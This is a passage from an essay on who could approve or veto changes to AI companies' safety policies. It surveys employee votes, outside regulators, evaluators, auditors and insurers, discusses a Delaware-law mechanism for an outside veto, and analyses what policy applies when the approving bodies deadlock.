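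The best evidence on German worker directors comes from a change in the law in August 1994. Until then, most stock corporations, even those with fewer than 500 employees, had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations below that size but kept the requirement for existing ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the change. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

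The study found no effect on wages, on the share of income going to labour or on how far companies shared higher profits with staff. Economists had worried that owners would invest less if workers could use board seats to claim the returns, a form of hold-up. The study found no sign of this, and if anything, investment seemed to rise. Because a company's founding date determined whether it had to have worker directors, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose worker directors with companies that didn't.

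In 1991, Finland gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) compared companies above and below that size before and after the law. Productivity and company survival improved slightly, while the number of people who quit didn't change. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped managers and workers share information. In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that companies with worker directors paid more, but that company size and union membership explained nearly all the difference.

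These studies mostly examined minority representation, which gives employees no veto. Research on German boards where employees hold half the seats finds larger effects but relies on weaker comparisons. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that companies with such boards traded at a 31% discount to companies where employees held a third of the seats. The law gives employees half the seats based on company size, so other differences between large and small companies may explain part of the discount. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) found that these boards protected skilled workers, but not unskilled ones, from layoffs when their industry did badly. The skilled workers accepted wages about 3.3% lower in return.

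That last result suggests a limit to what a company should expect from employee representatives. They can defend the people who elect them, though sometimes they defend only some of them. None of these studies measured whether representatives would refuse a profitable product because it might harm strangers.

Volkswagen is one discouraging case. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, while employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. Some engineers knew about the software, but there is no good evidence that those representatives did, so the employees' knowledge apparently did not reach the people they had elected.

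### The revolt at OpenAI

Employees of an AI company can defeat its board, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced Sam Altman's return in November 2023. More than 700 of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman.

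OpenAI's employees used their power against the board that was supposed to restrain the company, but that doesn't show they wanted a looser safety policy. The directors had told them little except that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Many employees were loyal to him or thought the board was destroying the company. They also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

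In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse a decision it had already made, which a right of consent would not have let them do. The right would matter most when staff disagree with their CEO, but in this case nearly all of them supported him. Trustees who refuse a change that the CEO and the staff both want could face a similar revolt.

Google's staff used similar pressure for restraint in 2018. About 4,000 employees, less than 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise without giving employees a vote. Informal pressure had won the policy but could not stop managers from withdrawing it when they judged that the opposition had faded.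 A right of consent would be more useful than a petition because it would still apply seven years later.

### Anthropic's Class E stock

Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some company matters. Its registration statement describes Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than its co-founders. The stock has no claim on profits, and its holders vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Before the filing became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a Reuters report that employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues.

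Class E gives employees no vote on the wording of the safety policy, so it affects the policy mainly indirectly. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust "with the employees". Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how the founders' joint share is voted. Four founders with enough employee support could therefore overrule the trustees.

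The trust could be overruled before the listing too. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that the power must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

A joint override has an advantage over one held by investors alone, because employees see more of the company's work than investors do and some joined it for its mission. If the founders want to weaken the trust, which is itself a veto player, the employees can use their own veto to preserve its powers.

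The override removes a protection when founders and staff agree. OpenAI's revolt was an alliance of this kind, between a popular CEO and employees whose shares were at risk. A similar alliance at Anthropic could use a formal procedure and wouldn't need to threaten a mass resignation. Founders and most employees own shares, unlike the trustees, so a dispute over an expensive safety rule could easily set the trustees against everyone else.

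Requiring employees to consent to an override protects the trust more if the voting rule is demanding. Suppose 2,000 employees have one vote each. The founders would need 1,001 of them under a simple majority of all staff, and 1,334 under a two-thirds rule. If 200 early employees had ten votes each and the other 1,800 had one, the early group could outvote the rest by 2,000 to 1,800. Early employees probably own the most shares and know the founders best, so weighting votes in their favour would make agreement between founders and employees a weaker safeguard.

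### Designing an employee vote

A company that wanted its employees' consent to policy changes would first have to decide who counts as an employee. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing leaves Mann, who co-leads one of its divisions, out of its definition of a co-founder. On a plain reading, the ban on co-founders holding Class E stock therefore doesn't apply to him. German law bars senior executives from voting for works councils, and an AI company could similarly exclude anyone who helped draft the proposal.

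Limiting the vote to safety staff would make the voters better informed and probably stricter. But managers decide who works on safety. If 35 of 60 eligible voters oppose a change, managers could get it passed by 25 votes to 24 by moving 11 opponents to other teams before the ballot. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Fixing the list of voters several months before managers submit a proposal would make this tactic harder. An all-staff vote is harder to manipulate, but salespeople and recruiters would greatly outnumber the people who understand the tests.

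A company could instead choose 25 technical employees by lot, give them the full evidence and a week to study it, and let them vote. In a close vote, each would have about a one in six chance of deciding the result. That would give them more reason than voters in a large electorate to read the evidence carefully, but also more reason to think about their shares in the company. A group this small could see sensitive test results that the company couldn't safely send to thousands of people.

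The ballot should be secret so that managers cannot reward or punish individuals for their votes. With the OpenAI letter, anyone could see who had not signed. An outside firm could run the ballot and publish only the totals. Secrecy protects voters less in a small group, where the vote is more likely to be unanimous and so reveal how everybody voted. It also does nothing about the financial motive.

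A quorum, or minimum turnout, can let opponents defeat a change by not voting. Suppose a company has 1,000 eligible employees, of whom 450 support a change, 100 oppose it and the rest don't vote. With a quorum of half the staff, the change passes if the opponents vote, because turnout is 55%. If they don't, turnout falls to 45% and the change fails. Anyone who votes then looks like a supporter, which undermines the secrecy of the ballot. A better rule would require a majority of the votes cast and support from at least, say, 40% of all eligible staff. The change in this example would then pass whether or not its opponents voted, and a small group of supporters still couldn't approve a change when turnout was low.

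Employee shareholding is the hardest problem to solve. An employee who joined in a company's first year may hold 100 times as many shares as a recent recruit. The early employee would have 100 times as many votes as the recruit if votes were proportional to shares, ten times as many if they were proportional to the square root of shares, and the same number if each person had one vote. One vote each is the best of these rules, since the policy exists to protect people outside the company and a larger stake gives an employee no better claim to speak for them. But it doesn't remove any voter's financial interest. Excluding all shareholders would leave almost nobody to vote, and excluding only those with large holdings would remove many of the most experienced researchers.

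American labour law also limits how closely a company could copy the German model. The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dominating or funding an employee organisation that deals with them over pay, hours or working conditions. A ballot on model testing would probably fall outside that ban, but a permanent, company-funded staff committee might violate it if the committee began to negotiate over the safety team's workload.

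An employee vote seems more useful alongside the trust's consent than in place of it, because the trustees have no shares to protect and the employees know what the tests found. If the rules also let employees send the trustees their reasons before the trustees vote, a large minority against a change could be useful even when it loses. If the trustees learned that 40% of the technical staff opposed a revision that management had described as routine, they would have good reason to refuse consent until they knew why.

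## Which outside party could hold a veto

Directors, trustees and employees all have ties to the company whose safety policy they would approve. The company may pay them, give them shares or help to choose them, so pressure on the company can reach all of them at once. An outside party might escape that pressure.

In the earlier figures, an interest had an 11.1% chance of capturing both the board and the trust. Adding a third body exposed to the same common cause lowered the chance of capturing all three only to 10.1%. If the common cause can't affect the third body, which still has its own 20% chance of capture, the chance of capturing all three falls to 0.2 × 11.1%, or about 2.2%.

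Besides independence, an outside party needs a legal right to stop a change, or the ability to accept such a right and defend it in court. It needs enough technical competence to tell a sensible fix from a dangerous loosening of the policy. It also needs to work quickly. Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026, so a reviewer that took 30 days over each revision would have spent 150 days of the year reviewing. It must also be willing to refuse, because a party that always consents only delays changes.

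### What outsiders can do now

Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has published gives an outside party the right to veto changes to its safety policy. Several outsiders have weaker rights. Some are told of a change, or read about it when the company publishes it. Others may review the company's work and report on it, but they can't stop anything.

In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it needed to avoid objections to its 2025 restructuring from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both set terms, and Delaware's include a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That right does not cover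 changes such as a new definition of a dangerous capability, so OpenAI could rewrite most of its safety policy without telling Delaware.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the OpenAI Foundation to give notice before any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the foundation's special shareholder rights, or a headquarters move out of California. For these four changes, the attorney general can ask for all the material facts and hire experts at the foundation's expense. Changes to the safety policy are not among the four. The attorney general does hold one veto, since OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's written consent.

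The memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, this right would cover a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework and give the committee a veto over the policy. But the memorandum says the right should match the practice before the restructuring, and in May 2026 OpenAI promised only to present material updates to the committee for oversight. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, and so can at least check which reading is right. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, argues that how OpenAI carries out the terms may matter more than the terms themselves.

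California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to all the large developers. As DLA Piper (2025) explains, a developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define the term, so the company is the first to judge which changes count. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits.

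SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). This makes it riskier to break a safety policy, but a company can avoid the penalty by loosening the policy first. Control over amendments therefore matters more than it did when the policies were only promises.

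New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A company that rewrote its framework would have to publish the new one, but the state has no power to approve or reject it.

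Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, their full framework and each update within five business days of confirming it. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of the framework it keeps for this purpose, so the AI Office can see more than the public does. This notice is faster and fuller than California requires, but it still arrives after the company has decided.

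The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work, and an independent committee of its board should receive the results, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

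These auditors will have a right to review the company's controls, but not changes to its policy. If the company dropped a control from its policy, an auditor might stop checking it.

| Arrangement | What it gives outsiders when a safety policy changes | Before the change takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's terms for OpenAI | Notice, if the change also significantly alters corporate governance | Yes |
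| California's terms for OpenAI | Notice, if the change materially alters the safety committee's authority | Yes |
| SB 53 | Publication with reasons, for material changes | No, up to 30 days later |
| RAISE Act | Publication | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Notice to the AI Office, with the full text | No, up to five business days later |
| White House accord | Review of whether controls work, but no right over the change | No |

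### Public bodies

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the best record of challenging an AI developer. After both intervened, OpenAI changed a proposed restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. But their authority came from charity law, and Anthropic has never been a charity, so neither office has the same power over it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are also slow. Delaware's Department of Justice opened its review of OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024 and took more than a year to finish it, although a restructuring worth hundreds of billions of dollars takes longer to examine than a revised test schedule. The department relied on outside lawyers and an investment bank, who could value OpenAI's shares but would be little help in judging a safety threshold for biological weapons. California could hire scientists,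 but it can charge the foundation for them only on the four matters that require 21 days' notice.

New York is building a more specialised office. From January, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will therefore learn what has gone wrong at several companies, which no single company's trustees can do. But it has few people to use this knowledge. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

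Of the candidates, the EU AI Office has the most legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If the office concluded that a loosened framework no longer met the Act, the company would have to change it back or risk losing the European market. This power is close to a veto, but it protects only the legal minimum. If the Act required a policy of at least 45 on the scale used in the worked example, the office could do nothing to stop a company from cutting its policy from 70 to 45.

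Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have staff who test frontier models and would understand most proposed changes, but neither can compel a company to do anything. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the federal government's framework for reviewing advanced models was voluntary, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. If an institute with a veto worked under unpublished rules, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed them.

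The risk of political pressure is a serious objection to giving any of these bodies a veto. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump said in September he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Members of such a board would owe their seats to a president with both donors and policy goals in the industry, though donations may buy less influence than people suppose. Pressure could also make a public body too strict. For example, a government could refuse a sensible revision to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

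A foreign body would be less exposed to American politics, which might sway both a company's board and its trustees at once, but it would face other pressures. The British government, for example, wants AI companies to invest in Britain and has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Evaluators, auditors and insurers

METR is probably the most competent private candidate. OpenAI credits it with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR has published its own views on what such a policy should contain. Trustees and shareholders could compare its later approvals and refusals with those views. A private evaluator can also decide within days, without a public hearing or a minister's approval.

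The weakness of giving an outside evaluator a veto is that it needs the company's cooperation to do its ordinary work. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may solicit" outside experts' input on risks and safeguards. If the evaluator blocked a change, the company might not invite it to test the next model. The agreement creating the veto would therefore have to guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed term, whatever it decided.

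The usual worry about commercial auditors is that they depend on fees from the companies they audit. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

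The six companies' pledge has none of these features. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it might well gain from stricter rules on who can do the work, but the question is fair because a company that can choose its auditor can avoid the strict ones.

Auditors also lack some of the expertise a veto holder needs. They check whether a company did what it said it would do, but a veto holder must judge what the policy should say, which involves questions such as whether a model that passes a certain test is dangerous. A good auditor could still confirm that managers had given the other veto holders complete evidence.

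Liability is a bigger problem for private bodies than for public ones, which the law often protects from lawsuits over their policy decisions. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had been negligent in certifying the maker of breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and held it liable to some of the women who had received them. An evaluator that consented to a looser AI safety policy could face similar claims after a disaster. If each consent carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 million judgment, its expected cost would be $200,000. Refusing would cost the evaluator almost nothing, so it would have a reason to refuse even good changes. The AI company could promise to cover such claims, as long as it couldn't withdraw the promise after a refusal. The evaluator should remain liable for consent given in bad faith.

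Insurers have money at stake, which ought to make them careful. An insurer could make cover conditional on the company keeping its safety policy and getting the insurer's agreement before loosening it. But the company could give up the cover, and the insurer would care only about losses it had to pay. If the cover has a limit of $500 million and a disaster does $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays for 0.5% of the damage. Insurers also have little experience pricing the risks that safety policies address, so most would have to hire evaluators to advise them.

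### An industry body

Other AI developers understand the technical questions as well as anyone, and they could approve each other's policy changes through a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. But they would protect the public interest poorly, because they all benefit from cheaper safety rules and each gains when a rival has to follow expensive ones. A competitor might therefore approve a weaker rule that it wanted to copy, or block a fix to a flawed rule if the fix would save money only for its rival.

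Such arrangements can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* shows the danger. A fire safety association was to vote on whether its model code should allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The court held that a steel conduit maker could be liable under antitrust law, even though it had not broken the association's rules.

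Developers can share safety research and agree on common tests with less risk. Mascellino reports that the companies in the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If an industry body held a veto, its own staff would have to decide without seeing competitors' commercial plans or taking instructions from members.

The table rates the candidates as of December 2026. The ratings are judgements, and those in the last column are the least certain because few of these bodies have had anything to refuse.

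| Candidate | Legal power | Technical competence | Independence | Speed | Willingness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Strong over OpenAI, weaker over others | Low, but can hire experts | High, though voters elect them | Slow | Shown in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Strong in Europe | Fairly high | Fairly high | Moderate | Little record |
| UK and US institutes | None over policy changes | High | Open to political pressure | Fairly fast | Little record |
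| Evaluators such as METR | None without an agreement | High | Good, but need access | Fast | Publish criticism |
| Auditors | None without an agreement | High on procedures, low on thresholds | Low while companies choose and pay them | Moderate | Probably low |
| Insurers | Only by withdrawing cover | Low | Fairly high, but narrow interest | Moderate | Some |
| Industry body | None, and an antitrust risk | High | Low | Moderate | Depends on rivals' interests |

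### How Delaware law allows an outside veto

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A promise to obey an outside evaluator may conflict with that rule, in which case a court might refuse to enforce the promise. A company can address this conflict in its charter, through a special class of share, or by contract.

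The safest place for the veto is the charter, the company's founding document, because section 141(a) expressly allows it to limit the board's powers. A clause could bar the board from loosening the safety policy without a named evaluator's written consent. Adding this clause normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% could probably supply that majority.

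A special share also depends on the charter, which sets out what each class of stock can do. OpenAI already has stock of this kind, called Class N, which the foundation holds. The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines, among other things. OpenAI could create a single share of another class for an outside evaluator. That share would pay no dividend and would carry a vote only on changes to the safety policy.

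Governments use the same device, often called a golden share. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. A few months later, according to press reports, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration signalled that it would use its veto. The share gave an outsider effective power over a Delaware company, and the administration used that power in a politically sensitive dispute about jobs.

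Contracts are easier to make because the board can sign one without a shareholder vote, but their legal position has changed twice since 2024. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, a veto over many board decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the agreement broke section 141(a) (Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*). The court accepted that the same provisions would have been valid in the charter (Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026)).

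Section 122(18) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, in force since August 2024, lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder to require the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. Many companies already had such agreements when the legislature passed it. The board sets the minimum payment or promise the company must get in return. A consent requirement is no longer invalid merely because the law or the charter gives the board power over the decision, but it is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would have been illegal even in the charter.

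In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the fund had about three years to challenge the agreement but waited nine. The time limit applied because the court treated the provisions as voidable rather than void from the start. The court did not decide whether they broke section 141(a). Shareholders can still object to how a company uses such a clause in particular circumstances, for example if an evaluator's refusal made the company lose an important product.

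Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders, and an evaluator usually isn't one. A simple agreement between Anthropic and METR would fall outside the section, so a shareholder could still argue that the agreement took too much power from the board. Anthropic could sell METR one share, which cost about $89 in late November, but its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. A better solution would be for Anthropic to make the contract with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already holds stock, and name METR as the body that must consent. The section says that the consenting bodies "may include" directors and stockholders, which suggests that others qualify, though a court might read it more narrowly.

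The trust could then sue if Anthropic changed the policy without METR's consent. The contract should let the trust seek an order restoring the old policy, because the trustees would struggle to prove a financial loss. It should also let METR itself sue, in case the trustees sided with the company. Anthropic and the trust could cancel an ordinary contract by agreement, so METR would also need the right to block a cancellation.

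As a smaller first step, OpenAI and California's attorney general could add any loosening of the company's safety policy to the matters that need 21 days' notice. The attorney general would then see the proposal before it took effect and could have scientists examine it at the foundation's expense. This would give the state no veto, but the Safety and Security Committee could wait for the scientists' findings before deciding whether to use its own approval right.

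## What happens when the approving bodies deadlock

If a trust or an outside evaluator refuses a change to a safety policy, some policy still has to apply in the meantime. The rules might keep the old policy in force, let it lapse, or halt the company's work until everybody agrees. Political scientists call the policy that applies without agreement the reversion point, or default. It also affects what the bodies agree to, because each compares a proposal with what would happen if it refused.

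### A proposer, an approver and a default

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a default fixed by law, such as zero or last year's amount. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and the worse the default is for the voters, the more they will approve to avoid it. In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is crumbling than if it is sound, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

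The same reasoning applies on the scale used earlier if the board is at 40, the trust is at 60, the existing policy is at 55, and only the board can propose changes. If the default is the old text, the policy stays at 55 because that is inside the gridlock interval. If the default is 70, the board gets 50, as in the earlier example. If the default is 90, such as an automatic halt to training and releases, the trust accepts 40, because 40 is 20 points from its ideal point and 90 is 30 points away.

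More generally, if the default d is 60 or higher, the loosest policy the trust will accept is 120 − d. The board gets 120 − d or 40, whichever is stricter. The table also shows what would happen if the trust wrote the proposal.

| Default | Board proposes | Trust proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy lapses) | 40 | 60 |
| 40 (someone who shares the board's view decides) | 40 | 40 |
| 50 (a neutral third party decides) | 50 | 50 |
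| 55 (the old text stays) | 55 | 55 |
| 60 (a slightly stricter interim rule) | 60 | 60 |
| 70 (a much stricter interim rule) | 50 | 60 |
| 90 (an automatic halt) | 40 | 60 |

A harsh default can therefore weaken the body that is supposed to resist loosening the policy. Although a halt would hurt the board more than the trustees, only the trustees have to choose between the board's offer and the halt once the offer is made. They would do better with the old text as the default, and best with their own ideal policy as the default. A halt would help them only if they could write the proposal.

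These results assume that the board makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows what the trust will accept. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The example also assumes, as before, that the trustees mind strictness and looseness equally. If they minded looseness twice as much, the board could use the threat of a halt to push the policy down only to 45. A default of 70 would still serve the trustees better, because the board could then push it no lower than 55.

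Trustees who could refuse and wait for a better offer might also do better, especially if each day of a halt cost the company millions of dollars. But repeated offers can help the proposer too. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make a new proposal after each vote, and finds that the proposer ends up with its favourite policy whatever the default. The result requires a rich set of possible policies. A trust with a single view on a single scale would refuse any further loosening once the policy was between 40 and 60. Trustees who voted by majority on testing, security and disclosure together might be more exposed to repeated proposals.

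### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal tested their model on Oregon school districts, which needed voters' approval for any budget above an amount set by the state constitution. That amount depended on each district's finances in 1916, so it varied widely, with little relation to current needs. In many districts it was too low to keep the schools open.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Officials proposed 14.3% more spending where the default budget was just too low to run the schools than where it was just high enough. The standard error gives a range of about 4% to 25%. Voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously, because failed votes had closed some districts' schools for several months.

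The study's results don't entirely fit the simplest version of the model. Among districts that could afford to stay open, those with higher defaults proposed somewhat larger budgets, whereas the model predicts smaller ones. Uncertainty about turnout might explain this. The researchers also had to estimate the amount needed to keep schools open from the same data.

The results of repeated votes are more worrying for a trust. Voters approved 69 of the 111 budgets at the first attempt and the other 42 within three more attempts. In 19 of those 42 districts, officials' second proposal was at least as large as their first, and only ten districts cut theirs by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some voters changed their minds, or turned out for the first time, as closure came nearer. Managers at an AI company could likewise resubmit the same text and wait for the trustees to worry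 about a deadline.

In 1987 Oregon raised the default to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This evidence is stronger than the 1971 comparison because it tracks a change in the default itself, although other conditions may have changed too.

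Not every proposer exploits a bad default. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that it was large Oregon districts that used low defaults and implied school closures to get more than voters wanted. Managers and trustees who deal with each other every month may behave more like the people in a small district.

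### When the old text stays

If the bodies deadlock, the simplest default is to keep the old text of the safety policy, as the consent clause outlined earlier does. Similarly, when the European Union's new budget is late, the EU can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. In the United States, by contrast, many federal agencies have to suspend work when Congress fails to fund them, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

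But the same policy text provides less protection over time when models are improving quickly. It may require a safeguard that newer models can get around, or leave out a danger that older models didn't pose. Suppose this effectively loosens the policy at 55 by 5 points every three months. After nine months it is at 40, where the board wants it, though nobody has voted for a change. The trust can't restore the lost protection, because the board would refuse.

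The same text can also become stricter in practice. A threshold places no burden on a company when no model comes near it, but it does once every new model might cross it. Anthropic was approaching such a threshold when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the example, if the board waited until the old text had the effect of a policy at 80, the trust would accept a cut to 40. So drift in either direction can eventually give the board what it wants, as long as only the board can make proposals.

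If the trust could make proposals, it could restore lost protection only after the policy had drifted below 40, because the board would refuse any increase before then. A company could instead write its policy in terms of the protection it must achieve, and let technical staff update the tests and safeguards without a vote. The policy would then go out of date more slowly, but whoever decided whether a new test was good enough would gain power. An outside evaluator could check those decisions every few months.

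### Letting the policy lapse or tighten

An expiry date seems to solve the problem of an ageing text, because managers would have to seek consent again. But it also gives them the advantage that Oregon's school officials had, because a trust at 60 would rather accept 40 than have no policy at all. When Congress considered making federal programmes expire unless it renewed them every five years, Romer and Rosenthal warned that agencies might gain, because legislators would approve generous budgets for programmes they couldn't bear to lose.

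California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework, so they couldn't legally let their policies lapse completely. But in the example, the board can get its own ideal point with any default at or below 40, so the legal minimum matters only if it is above 40.

A stricter interim rule avoids that problem, but one that is too harsh creates others. The US Budget Control Act of 2011 scheduled automatic spending cuts of about $1.2 trillion over a decade unless a bipartisan committee agreed on savings. Its supporters expected the cuts to be unpleasant enough to force a deal, but the committee failed to agree and the cuts began in March 2013. An AI company that relied on a similar penalty could face a long halt that neither the board nor the trust wanted.

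A milder rule might keep every existing safeguard and require an outside test before each release until the bodies agreed. The company would have to define carefully what triggered this rule. If the policy's strictness were 50 and any refusal raised it to 60, the trust would refuse every proposal, and managers would stop making proposals, even useful ones. The rule would work better if it applied only when the bodies missed a scheduled review date, rather than each time the trust refused a proposal.

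### Letting someone else decide

German law uses a third party to settle some disputes between employers and works councils. Each side appoints the same number of members to a conciliation board, and they agree on an impartial chair. If they can't agree, a labour court chooses the chair, so neither side can block the process by rejecting every candidate. The members vote first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the dispute again and vote with the chair. On matters that need the works council's consent, such as working hours, the board's decision replaces an agreement between the two sides. Either side can ask a court to overturn a decision that exceeds the board's discretion.

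An AI company and its trust could each appoint two experts and agree on a chair in the same way. This would prevent a lasting deadlock, but the trust would no longer have a real veto, because any two of the board, the trust and the chair could in effect change the policy. On the earlier figures, captured bodies would be more than twice as likely to be able to loosen the policy as when the board and the trust each have a veto.

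Expecting a third party to decide also changes what each side asks for. If the chair usually split the difference, managers who wanted 40 could propose 20 against the trust's 60. The trustees could respond by demanding 100. Major League Baseball reduces the incentive to exaggerate in salary arbitration by making arbitrators choose either the player's figure or the club's. A chair bound by the same rule would probably reject a proposal of 20, so managers would have a reason to propose a more moderate figure.

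Delaware courts can intervene in some corporate deadlocks, but they are a poor substitute for a conciliation board. Under section 226 of the state's corporation law, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable harm and the shareholders can't end the division. In 2015 the court ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two co-founders could not run it together. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017.

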